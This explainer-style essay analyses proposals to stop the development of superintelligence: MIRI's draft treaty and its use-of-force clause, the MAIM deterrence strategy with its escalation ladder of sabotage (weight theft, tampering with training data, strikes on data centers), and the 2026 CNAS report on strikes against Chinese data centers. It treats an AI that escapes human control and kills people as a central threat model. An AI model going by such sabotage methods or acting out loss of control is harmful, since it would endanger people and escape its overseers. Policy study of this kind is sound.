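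A definition earlier in the draft loosens these conditions considerably. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", defined there as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The law would therefore presume that a company had this aim if it repeated DeepSeek's 2024 training run without permission. Bombing the company might still be disproportionate, but the attacker would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone wanted it to be.

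In the draft treaty, milder measures come before force except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". MIRI's summary describes a stricter rule, under which members must exhaust the alternatives unless there is an emergency. The draft does not require members to wait and see whether the milder measures work.

A serious breach at a large data center would nearly always be an emergency. A site the size of OpenAI's in Abilene, running at half its peak speed, could in principle pass 10^24 FLOP in less than 20 minutes and finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about 12 days. The five days allowed for an explanation and one for access would take up half of those 12 days, and sanctions usually take months or years to work. The violator would first have to throw out the inspectors and reinstall the fast cables, which would give some warning, and a remote shut-off might make bombing unnecessary. A secret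 cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would leave time for diplomacy if someone found the cluster.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead. A country that wanted to break out of the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work. Keeping the chips makes the agreement much less burdensome, but leaves other countries very little time to respond to a violator without force.

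### Outsiders, nuclear powers and mistakes

Article XII would also apply to countries that never join. MIRI's main plan for them, described in a post about non-signatories, is to make joining attractive. Members would get access to AI chips and shared computing clusters, while outsiders would get no chips and face trade restrictions. MIRI expects this to work because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control most of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would need special treatment because China does not recognize it as a state. It could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

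If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence anyway, the team would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. The country under attack would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate.

Article XII has no separate rule for nuclear-armed states. Under its terms, the United States could bomb a data center in China, and China would already have agreed not to call it aggression. Neither government seems likely to keep such a promise. Scher and colleagues write that a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be about as dangerous as a full nuclear exchange, so they presumably accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent superintelligence, as Yudkowsky did in 2023.

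The safeguards against mistakes mostly apply after an attack. A member can complain that another has misused Article XII, and the council can punish an attack that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. The council acts only by consensus, so it could not punish the United States or China unless that country agreed. Neither Article XI nor Article XII mentions compensation, and the attacker need not show anyone its evidence beforehand. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

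### How other arms-control treaties handle violators

Neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention authorizes members to bomb another country, whether or not that country has joined. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' nuclear facilities, and its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Chemical Weapons Convention's governing bodies can recommend penalties such as sanctions and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

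The draft took its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas under the draft either of two members can stop it alone.

If a treaty leaves force to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or a friend. Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, examines this problem for an imagined treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He concludes that if the Council were deadlocked, the treaty would either fail or depend on a strike by some concerned state, which he calls vigilante action and contrary to international law. One remedy he discusses is to "contract around" the Council, meaning that the parties agree in the treaty itself on another route to enforcement.

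Article XII of the draft treaty tries to provide for the use of force. A member would appeal to the Security Council before using force, among other steps, but would not have to wait for an answer. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it stretches to cover "pre-emptive" attacks on AI development. Lawyers dispute how far that right extends, and members' consent to the use of force does not bind countries outside the agreement.

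Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programs, but no nonproliferation treaty authorized any of the attacks. The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They wrote it down because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because a written clause can limit what attackers do.

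MIRI also argues that there may be more fighting without Article XII. It says a government that came to believe superintelligence would kill its people might attack a foreign project whether or not a treaty allowed it, and that inspections and a complaints procedure would at least give that government something else to try. This is plausible if governments come to share MIRI's view of the danger. If they do not, the article would mostly give them an excuse for attacks they wanted to make for other reasons.

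### Would China comply, and would anyone sign?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China would not obey limits on AI. Its paper is about AI agreements in general rather than MIRI's draft. The institute argues that American law would make American companies more or less comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this with Germany's behavior after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. It adds that China gains by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and hardware.

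Scher and colleagues designed the agreement for countries that do not trust each other, with foreign inspectors at declared sites and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. These measures are reasonable for large, known data centers but much less convincing for a secret site in China. China could veto an inspection, leaving the United States to choose between attacking the site, withdrawing from the agreement and tolerating the site. China would have the same worry about a secret American site. But because China is behind in AI, it also has a reason to preserve the agreement, since a collapse would lift the limits on American companies.

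Others accept most of what MIRI says about the danger but prefer a slower, supervised build-up of AI. One critic reports that regimes like this one often broke down in war games, and thinks the research ban would hold back AI safety work because researchers learn a lot from studying capable models. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, or too untrustworthy to help, and that counting on them would be "an irresponsible gamble". They grant that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but think this less dangerous than the present course, which might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

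The terms for leaving may be the hardest for countries to accept. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and during that year hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that, it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. One critic asked what superpower would give up so much power with no way to take it back. A member of the drafting team replied that the drafters had no particular expertise on withdrawal and little confidence in these terms. They added that the agreement assumes leaders already fear superintelligence, and that a country outside it would either have no chips or risk losing its AI projects to sabotage. For most countries, that would be a strong reason to stay. But the United States and China already have large numbers of chips, and if one of them left and kept its data centers, the other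 would have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power.

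## Could rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the United States and China can already disable each other's AI projects, with or without a treaty, and that fear of attack could stop either from taking the risk of building superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data.

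### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, the AI may kill everyone. If they keep control, they may invent weapons that China cannot resist, perhaps including a way to disable its nuclear forces. China is in danger either way, so it has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. American promises of restraint would not help much, because nobody could hold the United States to them afterward. The same reasoning applies to the United States watching a Chinese project, or to Russia watching both. A government that understands this should expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance, and so may decide against making one.

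The argument depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.

Wildeford and Delaney, of the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubted that such a gap would open. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), they pointed out that China was only about six months behind, could probably steal American models, and could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate whatever the Americans invented. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could turn six months into a decisive lead. They wrote that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no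 state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, since MAIM depends on governments fearing a sudden leap, whether or not one would happen, but they would have to fear it enough to risk a war. Mazarr of RAND, a research institution that advises the American government, reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government seems to think this way yet. According to most accounts he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

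### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, so that a state can begin with something small and give its rival a chance to back down:

1. Espionage: spies read a developer's internal messages and break into employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage: hackers or compromised insiders steal the weights, tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
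3. Overt cyberattack: attackers delete code or disable a data center's cooling or power supply, and the victim can see that somebody did it.
4. Kinetic strike: the attacker bombs data centers or the power plants that serve them.
5. Broader hostilities: the attacker hits many data centers at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) consider kinetic strikes "likely unnecessary" and want governments to develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that treats MAIM as an alternative to an arms race, warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it calls dangerously unstable. MAIM would therefore become more dangerous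 as AI companies got better at security.

The second rung has a further problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back in any case. They also say that early attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to reconcile. The attacks least likely to start a war send the least clear signals, because a developer whose model turns out worse than expected may blame a software bug, and even one who suspects sabotage will not know whose line it crossed.

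The other measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* are meant to keep a limited attack from escalating. Governments would tell each other in advance which actions might provoke which responses, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would build large data centers far from cities and avoid attacking ordinary AI services. Inspectors, possibly AI systems that report only whether a site is building a destabilizing model, would reduce guesswork. States would also leave their data centers unfortified, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defenses and so stay vulnerable to each other.

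This is in tension with another part of the same strategy, which asks developers to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to observe AI projects and sabotage them. It is hard to see how a company could let Chinese intelligence in while keeping everyone else out.

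### Forecast or recommendation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as a situation that already exists, in which states can disable each other's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. It also recommends that states accept this situation, prepare for it and make it explicit. Someone could believe the description and still reject the recommendation.

The paper calls MAIM today's default condition, but in a TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt write that they expect it to "become the default regime". They want the United States to state its position on rivals' destabilizing projects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* urged policymakers to put the strategy into action, but the fund is the center's sister organization, so this was not an outside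 endorsement.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which of the two claims the paper was making. A commenter defending the paper under their essay conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter took the factual claim to be that large AI projects are currently vulnerable, and the recommendation to be that states should keep them vulnerable even as technology and security change.

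It is fairly easy to accept that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, but much less certain that any government is prepared to exploit this. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. One possible answer is that no state has yet made a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that spies and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. But governments prepare many attacks that they never order.

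The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that MAIM requires several beliefs to be common knowledge. Each power must take superintelligence seriously, think that its rival does too, and expect the rival to escalate until it either stops the project or starts a total war. He noted that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Superintelligence is vaguer than a bomb, so leaders could more easily pretend that nothing was happening. He still thought it worth being able to carry out such a plan, but he did not accept that states were already deterring each other this way.

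Delaney put numbers on the forecast, using the case in which the United States leads:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

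Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are only Delaney's judgment, but they imply a 42% chance of an effective Chinese attack, and a 17% chance of an effective attack after which the United States refuses to back down. About two in five effective attacks would therefore lead to the confrontation that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### How MAIM differs from enforcing a treaty

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members agree in advance which training is forbidden and when they may use force. MAIM instead lets any capable state act alone, on its own judgment and for its own survival, without the target's consent or anyone's authorization.

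MAIM is meant only to stop bids for dominance, not to impose a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because a treaty without verification or force behind it would be ineffective.

In practice the two proposals are closer than this suggests. If MAIM worked, nobody would complete a superintelligence for some years, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope states would use that time to build up inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to agreements that states can enforce. MIRI wants to set the red lines earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, because these are easier to watch than automated research. With red lines that early, the threat of sabotage would in effect ban the development of superintelligence, even without a treaty.

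Targets would still find it harder to know in advance what would provoke an attack under MAIM than under a treaty. A state that joins a treaty can look up the compute limit, but under MAIM an American company would have to guess what Chinese leaders regarded as a bid for dominance, and their view might change. Yudkowsky's test for good law was that people can predict and avoid its force, and MAIM would meet that test only if rivals talked to each other a great deal.

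### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), though the resemblance is looser than the name implies. In that nuclear standoff, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

| Question | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What should the threat prevent? | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
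| What sets off the response? | Missiles launched by the enemy | A judgment that a rival's project is becoming too dangerous |
| When does the response come? | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What does the response do? | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables the project, with worse to follow if that fails |
| What must each side keep? | Weapons that survive a first strike | The ability to reach the rival's project |

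MAIM has to work before the fact because nobody may be able to retaliate afterward. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets this out in a formal model. A state considering a nuclear first strike compares the value of victory, V, with the cost of the attempt, I, and the damage D that it will suffer if the other side retaliates. If π is the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy, attacking becomes worthwhile only above the threshold

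V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth at least 102 to justify a first strike with an even chance of success, and at least 910 with a one-in-ten chance. The threshold keeps rising as the enemy's ability to retaliate becomes more secure. A state that waits survives. According to the paper, deterrence by retaliation fails in the race to AGI because the loser can't retaliate and waiting isn't safe. The loser has no second strike left, and it suffers too if the winner loses control of its AI.

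MAIM tries to fix this by having rivals strike earlier, but the same formula shows a weakness. Let π now be the chance that a project survives sabotage. If rivals only wreck the project, there is no further damage, so D is zero and the threshold is the project's cost divided by π. For a $31 billion site like OpenAI's in Abilene, with a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the threshold would be $310 billion. A government that believed it could dominate the world would value world dominance at far more.

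Real leaders do not simply maximize expected value. MIRI points out that a cautious government might give up if it thought failure likely enough, but doubts that sabotage can make failure that likely. Developers can restore an earlier copy of the model, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped. Threatening targets unrelated to AI would raise D, but it would also turn a limited threat into the more dangerous kind that MAIM was supposed to avoid.

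### Which objections survive the reply?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and find that most are missing or doubtful under MAIM. Nuclear powers have a clear red line, can see an attack coming, and know who launched it. They can count on their own weapons to survive an attack and to get through defenses, are unlikely to lose control of them, and all understand the situation.

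Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM is closer to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program than to MAD. They are right about two of the seven, since a state that acts first does not need to identify an attacker or keep a force in reserve to retaliate. The risk of losing control of an AI is, if anything, a reason for MAIM. The others still matter. A saboteur needs a fairly good idea of what to look for, whether it can detect it and whether an attack will work, and its rival must believe that it has this knowledge. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states can observe each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a red line, and that vague threats can also deter.

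Their example of a vague threat also supports their critics' argument. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Wildeford and Delaney had cited a similar warning, from the 2018 American nuclear posture review, to argue that China might be too frightened to sabotage an American AI project. If such warnings protect the American power grid, they may well protect American data centers too. The United States could then race ahead while threatening anyone who interfered. A defender of MAIM who commented on their essay called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible, though destabilizing.

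Within days of the original paper, RAND published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). It argued that even a believable threat might not deter, because a state would lose much the same thing by stopping its own program as by having a rival wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would really press on whatever the consequences, but they say MAIM can be useful even if one did. The threat would push a determined rival toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival ignored every warning, its intentions would at least be plain. This is a sensible account of how pressure works, but it is a weaker claim than the original paper's. Slowing a rival and learning its intentions would be useful, but a state would still have to decide what to do if the rival carried on.

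Rehman and colleagues also feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that advance warnings and inspections would reduce them. This reply works as a defense of the forecast. But they would also have to show that an open threat is safer than the alternatives to defend the recommendation, and RAND's researchers have since proposed some alternatives.

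### The alternatives of 2026

In early 2026, Mazarr proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and data centers harder to damage, partly by dispersing, hiding and defending the data centers. He argues that this is closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

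In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) made a related case, also for RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

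Neither proposal would stop anyone from building a superintelligence that escaped human control, and preventing that is half of the argument for MAIM. Mazarr's proposal also depends on his expectation that AI will advance unevenly and in many small steps, so that no country gets far enough ahead to dominate. He admits that a single, obvious threshold could change everything. A promise not to attack probably wouldn't last long if one side thought it was about to lose everything.

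MAIM requires AI progress to be neither too slow nor too fast. If progress is slow, the follower can catch up or steal what it needs, so it has little reason to risk a war. If progress is very fast, the follower may not notice until it is too late. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in that range for how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence, but MIRI's critique says it could happen too quickly for anyone to react.

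## Why did a Washington think tank raise strikes on Chinese data centers in 2026?

MAIM would apply to any state that made a bid for dominance, including the United States. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on August 27, 2026, Jacob Stokes addressed the narrower question of what Washington should do if China were about to build AGI first. Stokes served on the national security staff in the Obama administration and now helps run Indo-Pacific security research at CNAS, which advises on defense and China policy. He asked the government to study and prepare for the option of bombing Chinese data centers, which goes further than the published summary suggests. Two weeks later, headlines in several languages wrongly reported that he had demanded the bombing.

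### What Stokes assumed and what he advised

Stokes does not forecast when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. He stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and works out the choices that the United States and China would face in four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of it.
3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both states have it.

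He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI emerges gradually and out of sight.

Stokes also describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and knock-on effects in politics. Loss of control is only one of the five, whereas it is Yudkowsky's whole case for force and half of the case for MAIM.

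The summary ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. The fifth is a scenario exercise to help officials work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. The sixth is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Most of the others are conventional. Stokes wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI, open diplomatic channels with allies and with China, track the inputs to AGI, and cushion its effects on society. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions bombing, and neither does the short notice in which CNAS (2026) promoted the report on September 2.

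The passages on bombing appear deeper in the report. In the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that this would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes him as judging that a strike would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

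The fullest account is a South China Morning Post story, which also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). According to the story, Stokes wrote that if China had AGI or was close to it, the US government should consider striking the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before China had developed AGI. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, while considering the risk of a general war.

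The press is unlikely to have made up these passages, because several outlets attribute similar ones to the report. At least one reader concluded that they were invented after not finding them on CNAS's web page, but that page carries only the summary and the introduction.

Stokes also discusses milder sabotage. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, he says a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leading state's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the quoted passage doesn't name a country. Stokes cites an Epoch AI estimate that American models are some months ahead, which makes China the laggard for now. If the passage accurately describes how states behave, we should expect China to be considering the same options against American data centers.

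### From an exercise to "bomb"

Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, saying that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then reasoned "backwards from the science to the policy implications".

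This request is more definite than the one in the summary. An exercise commits nobody to anything, and its players might well conclude that the United States should never intervene. Deciding what evidence would justify a strike is an early step in planning one. But it could also restrain a government, because a demanding standard set in advance would make it harder for officials to order an attack based on a rumor. Which effect would be stronger depends on who sets the standard, and nothing in the coverage indicates that Stokes addressed this.

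Some of the confusion about what Stokes proposed came from journalists who mixed what he wrote with what he said. In Wilkins's article, the sentence about crossing a major threshold is followed directly by the remark about nuclear weapons, as if Stokes had written both. He made the nuclear weapons remark at the event, and it was about the intelligence that agencies would need.

The headlines then grew stronger as the story spread. On September 4, Wilkins reported Stokes as saying it was "time to consider" strikes, and The Star's headline the next day said that someone had "urged" the United States to consider them. Both are defensible summaries of the full report. By September 11, the word "consider" had disappeared. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026; German for "crazy proposal") presented the proposal as a call for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centers. In TechRadar, Collins's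 *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) presented it as an order from a former Obama official. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classed the report itself as a hazard in an AI-generated entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

In 2023, people had similarly repeated Yudkowsky's policy without its condition, a worldwide ban. Here, they left out the difference between planning for strikes and recommending them. That difference is real, since armed forces prepare for many wars that nobody wants, but it does little to reassure China.

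### American and Chinese reactions

William Hartung, who analyzes arms policy for the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that striking Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Stokes had already conceded that risk. Hartung also said that an attack based on how the buildings "might or might not be used" would be "the height of recklessness". This objection is harder for Stokes to answer, because a data center that may one day train AGI looks much like one that never will, and a preventive strike would have to come before anyone knew which it was.

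Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, gave the strongest Chinese reply. According to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media's *US think tank lists bombing Chinese AI data centers as an option* (2026), Hu wrote on September 5 that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He said it should retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final card in any military confrontation with the United States. He added that he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would deter one.

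Hu's article is useful evidence of how such an American policy might look from Beijing, though it is not a statement of Chinese policy, since he holds no government post. Hu argued that Stokes's background as an official made the proposal worth taking seriously, and that some American strategists might regard force as a last resort for keeping their technological lead. An American official who read Hu's article could draw similar conclusions about China and feel the need to prepare for an attack on American data centers.

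Other Chinese commentators disputed the premise. Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, speaking in Kankan News's *AI expert: talk of attacking Chinese data centers shows America is anxious* (2026), said Americans were wrongly treating AGI like a nuclear weapon to be contained. He compared it to the internet, as a foundation for almost all future technology, and asked whether anyone would call the internet a weapon.

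Peng is right that a nuclear warhead has one purpose and AGI would have thousands, but this difference does not make the conflict easier to settle. If nearly all future technology will depend on AGI, American planners have more reason to fear coming second, and China has more reason to fight rather than go without it.

No American or Chinese official comments on Stokes's proposal in any of this coverage. The Chinese news site Guancha's *"Utterly reckless": US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centers* (2026) acknowledged that a think tank's report is not an American government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisoned the atmosphere. It offered only general principles for China's position, such as human control over military uses of AI. Both governments may have preferred to ignore the matter because they were preparing for talks on AI that month.

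### The argument from national advantage

Stokes was writing for Washington readers, many of whom already believed that the United States had to reach AGI before China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this belief to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when senior members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. Three ideas spread among policymakers: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, coming second would be a disaster, and almost any way of preventing it would be worth considering.

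Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a safety argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the greatest risks would come from a close race, in which each side abandoned caution for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first, and that a healthy lead would give the United States and its allies a margin for error. On this view, an American lead is good for everyone, which makes it easier to see holding China back as a public service.

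By the end of 2025, military action was a recognized part of this debate. A CNAS commentary in The Dispatch (2025) described proposals ranging from a government crash program to build AGI to military preemption that would stop anyone from building it. It recommended starting from humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Data centers became actual military targets in March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon's with drones. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

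Wanting to stay ahead of China does not by itself justify military strikes. An advocate of strikes would also have to show that coming second would do lasting harm, that China was really about to win, and that an attack would change the result. Stokes's own analysis gives reason to doubt the first two claims.

Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. The country that had it would still need to apply it to valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that the military advantage of having AGI first is easy to overstate. Armed forces adapt to what their enemies do, so even a perfect intelligence would have trouble winning an easy strategic victory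 over a great power.

Both arguments are reasonable for an AI that matches people at most tasks, but they are much less reassuring if that AI would soon build a far better one. The case for a strike depends less on AGI itself than on the rapid "intelligence recursion" that MAIM's proponents fear could follow it. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has little reason to risk a war over which country reaches a milestone first.

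A Chinese victory is also uncertain. Stokes worries about a surprise breakthrough and points to China's progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. But he also finds that AGI is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. His scenario requires China to overtake the United States with far less computing power, while pursuing a goal it has only partly adopted. A government can sensibly plan for this, but it would need strong evidence to believe it was happening.

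The third claim, that an attack would change the result, is in one respect easier to defend here than in Yudkowsky's proposal. He needs to prevent superintelligence for decades, whereas a country a few months behind its rival needs only a few months' delay to overtake it. Losing a single large site therefore matters more here, even if the developer has copies of the weights elsewhere.

But the delay would help only if American projects continued undisturbed, and Hu's article suggests they might not. If China retaliated by attacking the largest American data centers, the United States could lose more computing power than it had destroyed.

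If American spies could copy China's AGI, the United States could catch up without bombing anything and avoid this exchange. Stokes argues that China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify the theft legally and morally. But he admits that American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to gather technological secrets "for decades".

### How this differs from Yudkowsky's proposal

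The recommendation to steal the technology is the clearest sign of how much Stokes disagrees with Yudkowsky, whose 2023 article Wilkins mentions as a precedent. Yudkowsky thinks a stolen copy of a superintelligence would be as deadly as the original, while Stokes mainly worries that China would have AGI and the United States would not.

Suppose American intelligence discovers that a Chinese laboratory is a month from AGI and an American company is two months from it. If the systems were as dangerous as Yudkowsky fears, he would want both projects shut down and would support force against whichever country refused. Someone arguing from national advantage would want the United States to stop the Chinese project and let the American one finish. If the American company were ahead instead, Yudkowsky's position would be the same, but the national advantage argument would no longer justify an American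 strike and would instead justify a Chinese one.

Aschenbrenner's point about safety would close this gap only if the United States, having restored its lead with a strike, slowed down and used the extra time to be careful. But a government that had just bombed China would expect retaliation, and might be fighting a war in which it badly wanted whatever AGI could offer. It is hard to imagine it telling its developers to take an extra six months for safety tests.

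## Which AI training would justify a strike, and could anyone detect it?

Stokes asked American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify an attack on a Chinese data center. Supporters of a worldwide ban and of MAIM need an answer to the same question. Nobody can observe danger directly, so a government has to choose an observable sign that usually accompanies the danger and appears early enough for an attack to make a difference.

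### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What an observer would measure | What it misses | How early it warns | How the observer could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large cluster | Chips, buildings and power supply | Training spread over many small sites | Before training starts, often by months | The site may only serve customers |
| Passing a compute threshold | Operations used in one training run | Gains from better methods and from longer use of the finished model | During the run | The model may be harmless, or the estimate of its compute too high |
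| Reaching a tested capability | Scores on tests of hacking, biology or AI research | Abilities that nobody tested or that the developer hid | Usually after the dangerous model exists | High scores may not carry over to real work |
| Automating AI research | How much research AIs do without people | Dangerous models that people designed themselves | Perhaps years before superintelligence, perhaps weeks | Heavy use of coding assistants looks similar |
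| Intending to dominate | Plans, orders and private messages | Well-meant projects that escape control | Possibly years | Leaders boast, and informants lie |
| Refusing inspection | A government's answer to a request | Secret sites that inspectors do not know about | At any stage | The government may be protecting other secrets |

A large cluster is the easiest of these to detect, but its existence is weak evidence of danger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern continued, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to final training runs. Yet under the proposal in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, building a cluster outside the ban would have been enough to justify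 a strike.

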